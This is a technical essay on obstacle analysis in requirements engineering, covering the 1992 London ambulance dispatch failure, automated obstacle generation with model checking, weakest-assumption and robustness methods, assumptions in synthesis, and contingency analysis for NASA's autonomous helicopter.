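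Another pattern uses milestones. A crew at a station can respond to an order only after the order has reached it, so the goal fails if the order never arrives, or if it arrives and the crew doesn't respond. These two cases don't overlap, and they cover every way the goal can fail.

Proving a pattern correct doesn't establish that the domain property is true. In the ambulance system, the analysts treated two domain assumptions as domain properties, and both are too strong. An ambulance that waits at a red light makes no progress for a moment but may still arrive in time. When two ambulances attend the same incident, the equipment used on a patient may come from either of them, so a shortage in one doesn't necessarily leave the patient without equipment. Both derived conditions remain useful as warnings, but neither is strictly an obstacle, because the goal can be met even when they occur.

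A third option requires no logic at all. Engineers can go through lists of typical obstacles for each type of goal:

- If a component needs information, the information may be missing, late, corrupted, out of date or forgotten. The component may also confuse two objects, two values or two units of measurement.
- If it needs a resource, the resource may be unavailable, late, broken or the wrong one.
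- If a message has to be delivered, it may get lost or garbled, or reach the wrong place or arrive at the wrong time.
- If a component has to respond to a signal, it may overlook the signal, notice it too late or respond wrongly.

These lists resemble the guide words that safety engineers use to look for hazards in industrial plants. The lists are quick to apply, but van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the results are much less accurate and may be incomplete.

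### Ways of dealing with an obstacle

Once engineers have found an obstacle, they have to decide what to do about it. The table shows eight strategies from van Lamsweerde and Letier. Several of them address the same obstacle, in which an ambulance other than the one the software chose takes an order. The example in the last row is an added illustration.

| Strategy | Obstacle | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
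| Substitute the goal | The crew gets lost in unfamiliar territory | Allocate ambulances within a division instead of across London |
| Reassign it to another component | A different ambulance takes the order | Let the crews, not the software, decide which ambulance goes |
| Prevent the obstacle | A different ambulance takes the order | Have a person or an automatic system stop ambulances from leaving without an order |
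| Reduce it | A different ambulance takes the order | Reward crews for using the assigned vehicle, or penalise them for not doing so |
| Weaken the goal | The ambulance breaks down on the way | Require arrival only of ambulances that do not break down |
| Restore the goal | The crew ignores an order on its terminal | Sound an alarm, or detect the missing response and send another ambulance |
| Mitigate the effects | A different ambulance takes the order | Have the crew tell the radio operator, who corrects the record |
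| Accept it | A printed order is unreadable | Do nothing, if the crew can read the same order on its terminal |

Weakening a goal requires changes elsewhere in the tree. If an ambulance that breaks down no longer has to arrive, another goal must ensure that every reported incident eventually gets an ambulance that doesn't break down. Otherwise the system could meet the weaker goal and still leave patients waiting.

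Van Lamsweerde and Letier also describe a ninth strategy, changing the domain itself. If the printed order omitted the incident's location, a crew could find it only on the terminal in the assigned ambulance, and would have less reason to take a different ambulance. They note that this would be risky if terminals often broke down. Any countermeasure can introduce new obstacles, so the analysis has to be repeated.

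The method lists the options but does not choose between them. The choice depends on how likely and serious the obstacle is, and on what the countermeasure costs. The events of 1992 provide some evidence for this case. Managers had in effect relied on the software to stop crews from choosing their own vehicles, which the inquiry team called "misguided or naive". After 27 October the stations could choose again, and the partly manual system ran with reasonable success for a week. The service had also added call-takers, so the improvement was not due to this change alone.

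An even simpler countermeasure against wrong records was voice contact. On 26 October staff had been told to keep it to a minimum, which left wrong allocations uncorrected. Two days later the government announced that control staff would, where necessary, speak directly to ambulance crews to make sure they were on their way, according to Hansard (1992), the official report of debates in Parliament.

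Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later pointed out that this part of the method offers countermeasures but gives no guidance on where to put them in the tree of goals. In a large system, adding every exception to the original goals soon makes them unreadable.

### Comparing the obstacles with the events

Van Lamsweerde and Letier compared their obstacles with the failures described by the inquiry team. For the goals concerned with mobilising an ambulance and knowing that it has been mobilised, their comparison has 35 entries, not counting causes listed under them. Eight have a matching event from October or November 1992:

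- An order is not sent, because no telephone line is free.
- An order is not transmitted, because of radio congestion or a black spot.
- A different ambulance takes the order (this appears twice, under two goals).
- A crew forgets to acknowledge an order.
- A crew presses the wrong button.
- An acknowledgement is not delivered, because of radio problems.
- The dispatch software fails to record an acknowledgement it has received.

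The other 27 entries have no matching event. Most are plausible, such as an order sent to the wrong station, and the paper presents them as problems that could have occurred but didn't. But at least one may have occurred. The inquiry team mentions swapped call signs, which could well have led the software to record an acknowledgement for the wrong ambulance, yet the comparison lists no event for that entry.

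The paper concludes that its obstacles cover the various problems that occurred. This is true in a loose sense. "Order not sent" covers every reason for not sending an order, including the memory fault of 4 November, but reading that entry would not have led anyone to look for a memory fault.

An obstacle tree also shows only what can cause a goal to fail, not how one obstacle makes another more frequent. In London, wrong data led to late ambulances, late ambulances led to repeated calls, and the extra calls delayed the answering of new ones. Frustrated crews then reported their status less reliably, which made the data worse. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations of obstacles made the 1992 failures worse, and recommend countermeasures that address such combinations.

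### Would the method have worked in 1991?

The analysts knew how the system had failed before they started, and they reconstructed its goals from the same inquiry report that describes the failures. Hindsight could therefore have influenced which goals they wrote down, which domain properties they thought of and how far they refined each obstacle. They list "established work practice" as one cause of a crew taking the wrong vehicle, which is what the inquiry team had found.

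Van Lamsweerde and Letier don't address this objection directly, but they report a second test on a program for scheduling meetings. Another researcher, Colin Potts, had found 17 obstacles informally, and the formal method found all 17 and about a dozen more. The extra obstacles show that the method can go beyond a known list. Finding the 17 again is weaker evidence, because his list had already been published.

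The later paper *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) used a program to derive obstacles for the ambulance system. The program found all the obstacles that had been derived by hand, along with others, some of them related to failures in the inquiry report. So the derivation doesn't depend on an analyst remembering the outcome. However, the goals and many of the properties still came from the earlier analysis, so hindsight could have influenced them. The additional obstacles also show that the manual analysis had missed some, even though the inquiry report was available.

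Better evidence comes from what people knew before the launch. Some unsuccessful bidders for the contract had doubted that the radio network could cope. A review completed by April 1992 called for a test of the whole communications system under load. Managers knew that stations chose their own vehicles, since they hoped the software would end the practice. An analyst in 1991 who asked what has to be true for an order to reach the right crew could probably have learned all this from interviews.

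The inquiry team found no evidence that project managers acted on the review, and the board never received it. A list of obstacles might have had no effect either. Unlike a general warning about the radio network, though, it would have connected the problem to a particular goal and to patients waiting for an ambulance.

### The cost in time and expertise

Regression by hand requires someone who can write goals and domain properties in temporal logic, with quantifiers and deadlines, and also get the facts from dispatchers and ambulance crews. Few people can do both. Even experts make mistakes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier thank a colleague, Alessandra Russo, for finding an error in one of the ambulance regressions. Alrajeh and colleagues describe the technique as systematic but laborious to implement, and note that it had no software support. Patterns reduce the work, but only for obstacles that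 fit one in the catalogue.

The effort also grows with the level of detail. Treating the station printer and the vehicle terminal as separate components reveals more obstacles than treating "communications" as a single component, but each added component needs its own goals and properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend saving exhaustive analysis for safety and security goals. They don't report how many hours the ambulance study took.

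Building the tree of goals takes a lot of time and effort, even before anyone looks for obstacles. *A Practical Approach to Goal Modelling for Time-Constrained Projects* (Boness, Bartsch and colleagues, 2005) argues that this prevents projects under pressure from getting the benefits. The London project was under such pressure. The ambulance service signed the software contract in August 1991 for a system due on 8 January 1992. Most of the prospective suppliers had questioned that date, and the service had told them it was not negotiable.

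## Generating obstacles automatically with model checking and learning

In 2012 Alrajeh and colleagues automated most of the work of deriving obstacles. Their program takes a goal and a list of domain properties and returns obstacles as formulas in temporal logic. It combines two older techniques, model checking and inductive logic programming. A model checker searches every behaviour that a model allows, looking for one that breaks a given rule. Inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning, finds a logical rule that fits a few examples and background facts.

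### A train that must stop

The method is easiest to follow on a small example with a train, a signal and a driver. The goal is that whenever the signal is at stop, the train is stopped at the next moment:

StopSignal ⇒ ○ TrainStopped

The engineers supply two domain properties, each of them a condition that stopping requires:

- If the train stops, the driver was responsive.
- If the train stops, the signal was visible.

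They also list the events that make each fact true or false. For example, "stop train" makes TrainStopped true and "start train" makes it false. The driver can respond to the signal or ignore it. Fog can hide the signal, and it can lift. At the start, the train is moving, the driver is responsive and the signal is visible.

The program then works in rounds:

1. It builds a model of the domain, a diagram of states connected by events. The model contains every sequence of events that the domain properties allow. For the train, five states are enough.
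2. The model checker looks for a trace, meaning a sequence of events, that violates the goal. It returns a short one: the signal changes to stop, and the driver ignores it.
3. The model checker looks for a trace that meets the goal. It returns one in which the signal changes to stop and the train stops. A trace in which the signal never changes to stop would also satisfy the goal, but only trivially, so the program insists on one in which the train has a signal to obey.
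4. The learning program looks for conditions that are true in the violating trace and false in the successful one.
5. An engineer selects the conditions that are likely and serious enough to matter.
6. The program adds the negation of each selected obstacle to the domain properties and starts again.

For step 4, the program writes the goal as a default, much like McCarthy's rule for the rowing boat: after a stop signal the train stops, unless something obstructs it. The train did not stop in the violating trace, so the learning program has to find an obstruction that explains this without contradicting the domain properties. In the first round it finds:

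◇ (StopSignal ∧ ○ ¬DriverResponsive)

In words, at some moment the signal is at stop, and at the next moment the driver is not responsive. The second round therefore uses a model in which drivers always respond to a stop signal. Nobody believes this of real drivers. Excluding the first obstacle simply forces the model checker to find a different failure. This time the signal changes to stop and then something hides it, and the learning program returns:

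◇ (StopSignal ∧ ○ ¬SignalVisible)

In the third round, according to the paper, the model checker finds no violation, and the loop ends.

### How complete is a domain-complete set?

In symbols, the obstacles O₁ to Oₙ are domain-complete for a goal G when:

{¬O₁, ¬O₂, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the loop converges to such a set, as long as the goal does not contradict the domain properties. They also prove that every condition the learning program returns is an obstacle in the formal sense, so engineers don't have to check separately that each one is possible in the domain, as they do after a regression by hand. But they write that completeness is "bounded by what we know about the domain".

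In the train example, the two domain properties state what stopping requires, but not that a responsive driver and a visible signal are enough. If the brakes fail, the train can run on even though the driver responds to a visible signal, and this contradicts neither property. With these two properties alone, the two obstacles are therefore not domain-complete, and the model checker should find another violation in the third round. The loop can end there only if the model also contains another property, such as that a train always stops when the driver responds to a visible signal, but the paper doesn't print one.

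If the engineers include such a property, the program reports a complete set of obstacles that omits brake failure, because the model rules it out. If they leave it out, the model checker keeps producing a trace in which the train runs past the signal for no apparent reason. The learning program cannot return an obstacle that mentions the brakes, because no fact in the model refers to them. It may return only that the train did not stop, which is the negation of the goal. This counts as an obstacle, and excluding it guarantees the goal, so the theorem holds, but the engineers learn nothing about why the train might not stop.

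The unexplained trace is still useful. An engineer who sees a train run past a visible signal while the driver responds will probably think of the brakes and add a property about them. In the ambulance study, the model checker similarly returned a trace in which an incident was resolved before any ambulance had set off. This pointed to a missing domain property, that an incident is resolved only if an ambulance has intervened.

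Strange traces therefore partly answer the objection that the method cannot find what nobody wrote down. They help engineers notice missing properties, because a model with too few properties allows traces that could not really occur, and some of these look odd. They do not help with false properties, which remove real possibilities from the model, because an engineer cannot notice a trace that the program never produces. If an engineer had entered "both shock absorbers compress whenever the aircraft is on the runway" as a domain property of the A320, the loop would have excluded the Warsaw accident from the start.

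### The ambulance system again

In the ambulance study, where the program found more obstacles than the manual analysis had, one of the goals was the 11-minute limit for a mobilised ambulance to reach the incident. The domain properties included two necessary conditions: until it arrives, the ambulance stays mobilised and stays in service. The program compared a trace in which the ambulance goes off duty on the way with one in which it arrives. Its obstacles included these:

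- The ambulance is out of service.
- Someone withdraws the ambulance's mobilisation.
- Someone ends the ambulance's allocation to the incident.

The first two conditions cover obstacles that the manual analysis had obtained from a pattern. The third has no counterpart among the pattern results. Alrajeh and colleagues relate their additional obstacles to the inquiry report's finding that ambulances failed to reach incidents because of incorrect allocations. As printed, the third condition is too broad, because it is also true of an ambulance that arrives after five minutes, finishes the job and is free again after ten.

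The method is known to produce over-general obstacles. In the train example, the program could return an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal was not at stop. It helps to supply several successful traces, including some in which the train stops without a signal.

Another result seems to come from a mistake in the model. For the goal that an intervention resolves the incident, the learning program suggested as an obstacle that the ambulance is unavailable at some point after intervening. The published definitions reverse availability, so that assigning an ambulance makes it "available" and freeing it makes it unavailable. Someone frees the ambulance in the failing trace but not in the successful one, so the program found a real difference between the traces, but that difference doesn't explain why the incident remains unresolved.

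The selection step is necessary partly because of results like these. An engineer has to discard conditions that make no sense and judge the likelihood and severity of the rest, and the method provides no figures for either. Selection also conflicts with completeness. If the engineer rejects an obstacle as too unlikely, the traces that contain it stay in the model, and the loop cannot finish until someone accepts an obstacle that covers them.

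Alrajeh and colleagues consider the technique scalable based on medium-sized case studies, but they report no running times. The time to translate a formula can grow exponentially with its length. They expect this to be manageable because the program handles one goal at a time, and individual goals and properties tend to be short.

### Revising the goals

Engineers who have a list of obstacles still have to work out how to change their goals. In *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models*, Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2016) automated two of the strategies for dealing with obstacles, weakening a goal and replacing it with another. Their program needs more input than the earlier one. It takes the whole tree of goals, the domain properties, obstacles that someone has already ranked by importance, and, for each obstacle, some traces in which it occurs and some in which it doesn't.

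The program searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every goal hold in every supplied trace. It has to work on the whole tree, because after one subgoal is replaced, the subgoals together usually no longer imply their parent goal. In the handbrake example, where starting the air conditioning could release the brake, the engineers first added a handbrake button and an electronic controller to the domain. The program then replaced the accelerator pedal with the button in six goals. In a second round, it replaced the motor's speed with the controller.

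The ambulance study shows how much the guarantees depend on the traces. The original goal required every mobilised ambulance to arrive in time, and the obstacle was a breakdown on the way. The program proposed three weaker goals, and Alrajeh and colleagues prefer the one that requires timely arrival whenever an ambulance is mobilised and not broken down. In the trace they supplied, the ambulance breaks down at the moment it sets off. If it broke down a minute later, the preferred goal would still fail, because the ambulance would have been mobilised and working for that first minute. Another round with such a trace would expose the gap. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that the revised tree is fully correct only if the traces cover everything that can happen in the domain.

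### The weakest assumption of a program

An older method starts from a finished design and asks which environments it can work in. Conventional model checking tests a component against an environment that may do anything at all, and reports a failure if any behaviour of that environment leads to one. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, consider this too pessimistic, since most components only ever have to work in particular surroundings. Their algorithm gives one of three answers:

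- The component has the required property in every environment.
- It lacks the property in every environment.
- It has the property in exactly those environments that satisfy a certain assumption, which the algorithm computes.

Write M for the component, P for the property and E for any environment, with ‖ meaning that two things run side by side. The computed assumption A then satisfies:

E ⊨ A if and only if E ‖ M ⊨ P

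This makes A the *weakest assumption*. It excludes every environment in which the component could fail and no environment in which it would work.

Suppose a program and its environment both write to a shared variable but must never do so at the same time. A lock, which only one of them can hold at a time, protects the variable. If the program writes without the lock, the algorithm returns "in every environment it fails". If the program always uses the lock, the algorithm returns the assumption that the environment uses it too.

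The calculation has three steps:

1. Combine the model of the component with the property, so that every violation leads to a special error state. Hide the events that the environment cannot influence.
2. Treat as an error every state from which the component can reach the error state through hidden events alone, because no environment could then prevent the failure. If this includes the starting state, the component fails in every environment.
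3. Remove the error state and everything that leads to it. The remaining behaviour is what the environment may do. If a sequence of events may or may not end in an error, depending on what the component does internally, the algorithm excludes it.

Step 3 takes time exponential in the number of states in the worst case. The algorithm handles only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, so it cannot handle an "eventually" goal that has no deadline.

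Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the algorithm to control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover. The software carries out plans it receives from a planning program, checking conditions before, during and after each action. One developer suspected that the main coordinating part and the part that checks conditions could interfere with each other over a shared variable, but had not managed to make that happen. After the coordinating part had read the variable, the part that checks conditions was not supposed to read it until the coordinating part had cleared it.

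The model of the condition checker, its locks and this property had 524 states, and the resulting assumption had seven. The assumption requires the coordinating part to acquire a particular lock before reading the variable and hold it until clearing the variable. The design of the coordinating part satisfied this assumption, which gave the developers more confidence in the software.

The weakest assumption identifies the same failures as a complete set of obstacles, since any environment that violates it can make the component fail. The algorithm derives this assumption without any domain properties, but it cannot establish whether the assumption is true. For the A320's reversers, it would have produced the assumption about the shock absorbers that proved false at Warsaw, but someone would still have had to ask whether that assumption holds in a crosswind.

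Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, propose using generated assumptions to monitor the environment after deployment and to trigger recovery actions when the environment violates them. They also report that the original algorithm for generating assumptions produces nothing if it runs out of memory. Their alternative builds the assumption in stages, starting from an approximation and using failed checks to strengthen or weaken it.

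*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the idea to systems that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. The method computes the weakest assumption that the rest of the system makes about the network's outputs, and a monitor checks the actual outputs against it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that engineers may have to use a stronger assumption instead, one that a program can check efficiently and people can understand. A stronger assumption produces false alarms because it excludes some environments in which the system would have worked.

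### Robustness against an operator's mistakes

*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) uses the weakest assumption to compare designs. Engineers first describe how the environment normally behaves. A design's robustness is then the set of unexpected behaviours it can tolerate, which are those that its weakest assumption allows but the engineers' description does not include.

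One of their case studies is a radiation therapy machine modelled on the Therac-25, which killed patients with overdoses. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode, which uses a current about 100 times higher. A device called a spreader weakens the X-ray beam and must be in place whenever the machine fires in X-ray mode. The operator normally presses X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm and B to fire. The design is safe as long as the operator follows this sequence.

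Suppose the operator presses X by mistake, goes back with the Up key and then presses E, Enter and B. The spreader moves out of the way for the electron beam, but the part that sets the beam may still be switching modes when the operator presses B. If it is, the machine fires X-rays with no spreader in place. This is one of the failures that occurred with the real Therac-25.

In a revised design, B works only after the beam has finished switching. The analysis found three kinds of operator behaviour that the new design tolerates and the old one doesn't, including the sequence X, Up, E, Enter, B. The reverse comparison found none, so the new design is strictly more robust. Each model had only 19 states, and the first comparison took less than a second.

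The set of tolerated behaviours can be infinite, so the program groups behaviours that depart from normal at the same point and with the same action, and uses the shortest one to represent each group. It can also use a model of typical faults to explain a deviation. For the therapy machine, Zhang and colleagues took this model from research on human error. In it, operators skip an action, repeat it or perform it at the wrong time. These errors resemble the typical obstacles on the ambulance study's checklists, but here the program works out which of them the design can withstand.

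The result depends on the property as well as on the design. The original design tolerated fewer mistakes when the property also ruled out firing the electron beam with the spreader in place, which would give the patient too little radiation. In a second case study, on network protocols, Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that a protocol with no error handling was robust against corrupted bits. This was because they had required only that sending and receiving alternate, not that the receiver get the bit the sender sent.

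The measure covers only safety properties, and in this form it compares existing designs. A follow-up, *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, adds "behavioral robustification", a technique for making a design more robust.

### Assumptions for a program that does not exist yet

In reactive synthesis, engineers write only the specification, and an algorithm generates a program that meets it. The algorithm treats synthesis as a game in which the environment tries to violate the specification and the program tries to satisfy it. If the environment can always win, no program can meet the specification, and the specification is called *unrealizable*. A common reason is that the engineers left out an assumption about the environment.

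Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for the missing assumption in the specification alone. Their example has two rules. Every request must eventually receive a grant, at the next step or later. After a cancel signal or a grant, there must be no grant at the next step. An environment that sends the cancel signal all the time makes the first rule impossible to meet. Several added assumptions would solve the problem:

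- The environment never cancels. This works, but the generated program could then ignore the cancel signal altogether.
- The environment stops cancelling again and again, for ever. This restricts the environment even when there are no requests.
- After each request, there is a later moment at which the environment is not cancelling. This is closer to what the engineers want.
- The same, but only for requests that have not yet received a grant. This is weaker still, and it is sufficient.

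Chatterjee and colleagues show that in some situations there is no single weakest assumption. Different programs can meet the same specification, and they may require different things from the environment. In the 2002 method, by contrast, the program is fixed and has exactly one weakest assumption. In other situations a weakest assumption exists, but finding it is NP-hard, which makes an exact answer impractical for large specifications. According to the survey *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), one can avoid this difficulty by accepting a locally minimal set of assumptions, meaning that removing any one of them would make the specification unrealizable again.

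The automata this method produces can be hard to read. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) presents an algorithm that generates short formulas instead, using a loop like the one for obstacles. If the specification is unrealizable, the algorithm computes a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to win whatever the program does. It then proposes assumptions that would rule out this strategy, adds one and tries again.

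In a version of the request example, the program must also keep issuing valid grants, and no grant is valid while a "clear" signal is on. The environment's first winning strategy is to keep both the request and clear signals on. One assumption the algorithm proposes is that the request signal turns off again and again. This rules out that strategy, but the environment still wins by leaving the clear signal on and varying its requests, so the algorithm needs another round.

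The user can help by naming the variables that seem to cause the problem. The algorithm also discards any assumption that contradicts the specification's other assumptions, because contradictory assumptions would make every specification count as realizable. Any solution it finds is correct, but it searches only to a depth the user sets and may find none.

Later work reduces the manual effort and removes redundant assumptions. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, derive assumptions directly from the part of the specification that makes it unrealizable, with no input from the user. They report that their assumptions are weaker than those produced by the methods they compare against. When assumptions are added in rounds, a later one may also rule out the strategies that earlier ones were added to exclude, which makes the earlier ones redundant.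 *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) presents an algorithm that removes these redundant assumptions.

All these methods add an assumption because the program needs it, which is no evidence that the assumption is true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* points out that the generated program guarantees nothing if the real environment breaks the assumption. The next step in obstacle analysis would be to look for what could make the new assumption false.

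### What each method needs

| Method | Input | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating obstacles | A goal, domain properties, and the events that change each fact | Select obstacles and notice missing or false properties |
| Revising goals | The tree of goals, domain properties, ranked obstacles, and traces with and without each obstacle | Extend the domain and choose between revisions |
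| Weakest assumption | A finite-state model of the program and a safety property | Find out whether the real environment meets the assumption |
| Robustness | The same, plus a model of the normal environment and, for explanations, a model of typical faults | Judge which deviations matter |
| Refining assumptions in synthesis | A specification in temporal logic and, in some versions, the suspect variables | Decide whether the added assumptions are true and intended |

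Most of these inputs are missing for an LLM agent. For example, nobody has a finite-state model of the language model. The programs around the agent are easier to model. A permission check or a confirmation step has few states, so engineers could treat the agent as part of the check's environment and compute the check's assumptions about the agent's requests. Generating obstacles requires only a goal and domain properties, not a model of the agent, but a person or possibly a language model would still have to supply those properties.

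## Obstacle analysis on a NASA autonomous helicopter

Engineers can also do obstacle analysis without temporal logic or a model checker. A NASA team did so in the mid-2000s for a small helicopter that was already flying, while its software was taking over more decisions from people on the ground. Unlike the ambulance analysts, who knew how their system had failed, this team had to find most of the problems in advance.

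The helicopter belonged to the Autonomous Rotorcraft Project, which the US Army and NASA launched in 2000 (Whalley, Waldman and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Rotorcraft Project*). The project added computers, GPS, radio modems and three cameras to two Yamaha helicopters built for treating crops by remote control. In *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle*, Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues (2007) looked for "contingencies", their word for obstacles that can arise while the system is operating. These include equipment failures, such as a broken camera, and external conditions, such as a strong crosswind.

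### What the remote pilot had been checking

At first, a pilot on the ground steered the helicopter around buildings by remote control. Software then took over in stages. The stages below come from Lutz and colleagues, but most of the assumptions are inferences from those stages.

| Stage | How the helicopter avoids collisions | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pilot steers it from the ground | The pilot can see the building, and the radio link works |
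| 2 | Software calculates a path before take-off and follows it | The map shows every building in the right place, and nothing new gets in the way |
| 3 | The calculation also includes objects that appear during the flight, such as another helicopter | Something detects the object and passes on its position in time |
| 4 (planned) | Software plans the path from camera images during the flight | The images are usable, recent and labelled with the right position |

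When software flies a helicopter along a path calculated in advance, an up-to-date map becomes a domain assumption. A human pilot doesn't depend on the map in this way, because a pilot who sees a new crane can fly around it. *Design, Integration, and Flight Test Results for an Autonomous Surveillance Helicopter* (Whalley, Freed and colleagues, 2005) describes test flights in which the team knew where the obstacles were and had entered them on a map. The team simulated the discovery of new obstacles by adding virtual ones. The flights went well, but they tested the route planning and not the accuracy of the map.

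Before the helicopter switched from remote control to computer control, the ground crew went through a checklist. *The NASA/Army Autonomous Rotorcraft Project* (Whalley, Freed et al., 2003) describes a plan to have software decide whether to switch, using a model of the components that each flight mode depends on. A crew member can also delay the switch because of something that isn't on the checklist, such as an odd noise, which the software would miss unless its sensors and model covered it.

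Lutz and colleagues make the general point that replacing people with software creates new subgoals, which bring new obstacles. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly warns that robots working on the ground or near railways have to cope with outside factors, such as trespassers, that human-operated systems can often manage better.

Autonomy also removes obstacles, because software reacts faster than a person on the ground and can keep the aircraft safe when no operator is available. The general strategy for dealing with obstacles that applied most often to this aircraft was reassigning a task to another component, typically from ground control to onboard software. Reassigning tasks also created new assumptions, so the team had to repeat the analysis as the software took on more tasks.

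### How the team looked for obstacles

The project asked for an analysis of two subsystems, communications and vision. Two of the analysts, Ann Patterson-Hine and Robert Harris, had co-written the project's 2003 overview. Written documentation was limited, and the analysts learned most of what they knew about the system from weekly team meetings and conversations with the project's experts.

The team followed the same steps as the ambulance study, from goals to countermeasures, and added a final step of choosing which countermeasure to use. They worked informally and by hand. They drew goal trees only where developers were confused or disagreed, and otherwise worked from diagrams they had already made of the software's architecture, states and dependencies.

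To find the obstacles, they combined two established techniques from safety engineering. The first works forwards from a possible failure to its effects. For every input to the software, the analysts asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong or badly timed, much like the checklists in the ambulance study. They also asked what would happen if the software froze or entered the wrong state. For a request to process a camera image, the results were:

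- **Missing:** the image stays uncompressed and may exceed the available memory. The software should compress images by default.
- **Wrong:** the settings don't suit the conditions, and the image may be too poor for a landing. The software should restrict the settings according to the mission and the resources available.
- **Badly timed:** the software processes an earlier or later image instead. Each image should carry a time stamp.

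In the second technique, the analysts draw a *fault tree* of the combinations of causes that would make a goal fail. This resembles regression, except that experts supply each step from their own knowledge. It led the team to conditions outside the software, such as a crosswind, which can keep the camera from taking the images needed to find a safe landing site.

Another obstacle was that someone might forget to remove the camera's lens cap, which had happened on other unpiloted aircraft. Software that uses the camera to find a landing site cannot land the helicopter with the lens covered, although a pilot watching from the ground can.

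### From a failed image to a backup camera

The helicopter estimated distances by comparing images from a left and a right camera. Stereo imaging was therefore a subgoal of landing safely without a pilot. The team's fault tree for it has three levels:

1. Stereo imaging fails if either the left or the right image fails.
2. The left side has both a greyscale and a colour camera, so the left image fails only if both cameras fail.
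3. A camera's image fails if it is too dark or too bright. A forgotten lens cap, for example, makes it completely black.

To detect these obstacles, the software runs a sequence of checks on the images. If the right image is bad and the left one is good, the problem is in the right camera. If both are bad, the published part of the sequence identifies the stereo processing as the source. That conclusion is justified only if earlier checks have ruled out a cause that affects every camera, such as fading light.

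The response depends on the diagnosis. If the left greyscale camera fails, the colour camera can replace it. If the colour image is too bright, the software adjusts the camera. For a landing at twilight, the software can change the image compression settings, but only if the program that handles the response controls them.

The team modelled these failures in TEAMS, a commercial tool for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems. TEAMS groups failures that it cannot distinguish using the available data. At one point, one group contained a dirty lens and an error in the distance calculation. Both would spoil the stereo imaging, but cleaning the lens would fix only the first.

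The analysts then automatically translated the sequence of checks into the planning software's language and ran it on the helicopter, which was switched on but stayed on the ground. They simulated failures, for instance by covering a lens by hand, and confirmed that the software had the data and controls it needed to respond. They found no further problems with the requirements, but the test covered only obstacles the team had already thought of.

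### Losing the radio link

The second subsystem had the goal of two-way communication between the helicopter and the ground station. One obstacle had already occurred in operation: other wireless devices nearby interfered with the signal. Lutz and colleagues considered four responses:

- Return control to the remote pilot.
- Accept the risk.
- Avoid using the wireless channel in crowded surroundings.
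- Switch to another means of communication.

The team judged the last option the best, but it needed hardware and software that the helicopter didn't have yet. Until then, the required response to interference was to return to human control. The team added an "Availability Indicator" to options like this to record whether the necessary component was installed. Without it, programmers might write software that relied on equipment the helicopter lacked.

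Human control also requires that a pilot be ready and that the interference not affect the pilot's radio. Whalley and colleagues describe a remote-control receiver separate from the data modems, along with two timers. If the flight computer stops sending commands, the first timer gives control to the remote-control receiver. If no commands arrive from that receiver either, the second timer sets the engine to idle and the rotor blades to minimum lift, so the helicopter comes down wherever it is.

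Many unpiloted aircraft of the time relied on ending the flight this way, sometimes with a hard landing. The project team wanted the helicopter to fly to a safe place chosen in advance and land normally. This is better for anyone underneath, but it also requires that the navigation works and the chosen place is clear, and no pilot can step in if either assumption is false.

New features could also make an old response unsafe. When the helicopter gained the ability to pivot around a target by itself, the team had to check that its response to lost communication still worked. The team also had to recheck responses when it temporarily removed features for a demonstration, because it often cut down the current software instead of going back to an earlier version, and the old checks might not cover the result.

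### What the analysis added

Lutz and colleagues don't give a total for the contingencies or requirements they found. Their only counts are 21 possible failures for one goal and 29 for another, and a possible failure is not yet a new requirement. They also don't compare their results with an earlier list of requirements, so it is unclear how many requirements were new to the project.

Most of the newly identified requirements concerned something the software had to detect or do but couldn't, usually because it lacked the data. For example, the camera software could run out of memory for images. One solution was to use the helicopter's position and the camera's direction to keep the images most likely to show the target, but the camera software had no access to the GPS data. In other cases, the software had to change a setting it didn't control, such as the priority an image needed before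 the software would store it.

These gaps arise naturally when decisions move from people to software. An operator at the ground station can combine a map and a video image by looking at adjacent screens, but someone has to connect a program to each source of data.

It is hard to establish how much of this was due to obstacle analysis, because no second team analysed the same helicopter without it and the two older safety techniques had identified most of the failures. Lutz and colleagues see a key benefit in how the method helped them compare possible responses, since its goals and resolution strategies structured the discussion. This is plausible, but they were assessing their own work.

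The paper also acknowledges that the analysis covered only selected parts of the system and could not guarantee completeness. The existing method gave little help in tracing a failure to its source. For example, it is much harder to find out why the radio link has gone silent than to notice that it has. The method also gave little guidance on how new features might interfere with each other.

Expert judgement remained necessary throughout, especially in choosing how to respond to obstacles. For example, the helicopter had two distance sensors that differed in power use, precision and range, and neither was better in every situation. In the typical project described by van Lamsweerde, checking models with stakeholders and negotiating alternatives takes about 9% of the effort. Lutz and colleagues rank the same work as their most time-consuming activity, although they kept no record of hours.

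Lutz and Patterson-Hines (2006) report in *Contingency Software in Autonomous Systems* that they also applied their results to the Mars Science Laboratory.

### Sandbags and shrubs

Later flights of a full-size helicopter, a UH-1, give better evidence that handing decisions to software exposes new assumptions. The helicopter's software chose a landing site and landed there, with a safety pilot on board. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) compares the software's decisions with those of a qualified pilot. US Navy and Marine Corps pilots check a site's size, slope, wind and elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. The software covered all of these except elevation and power.

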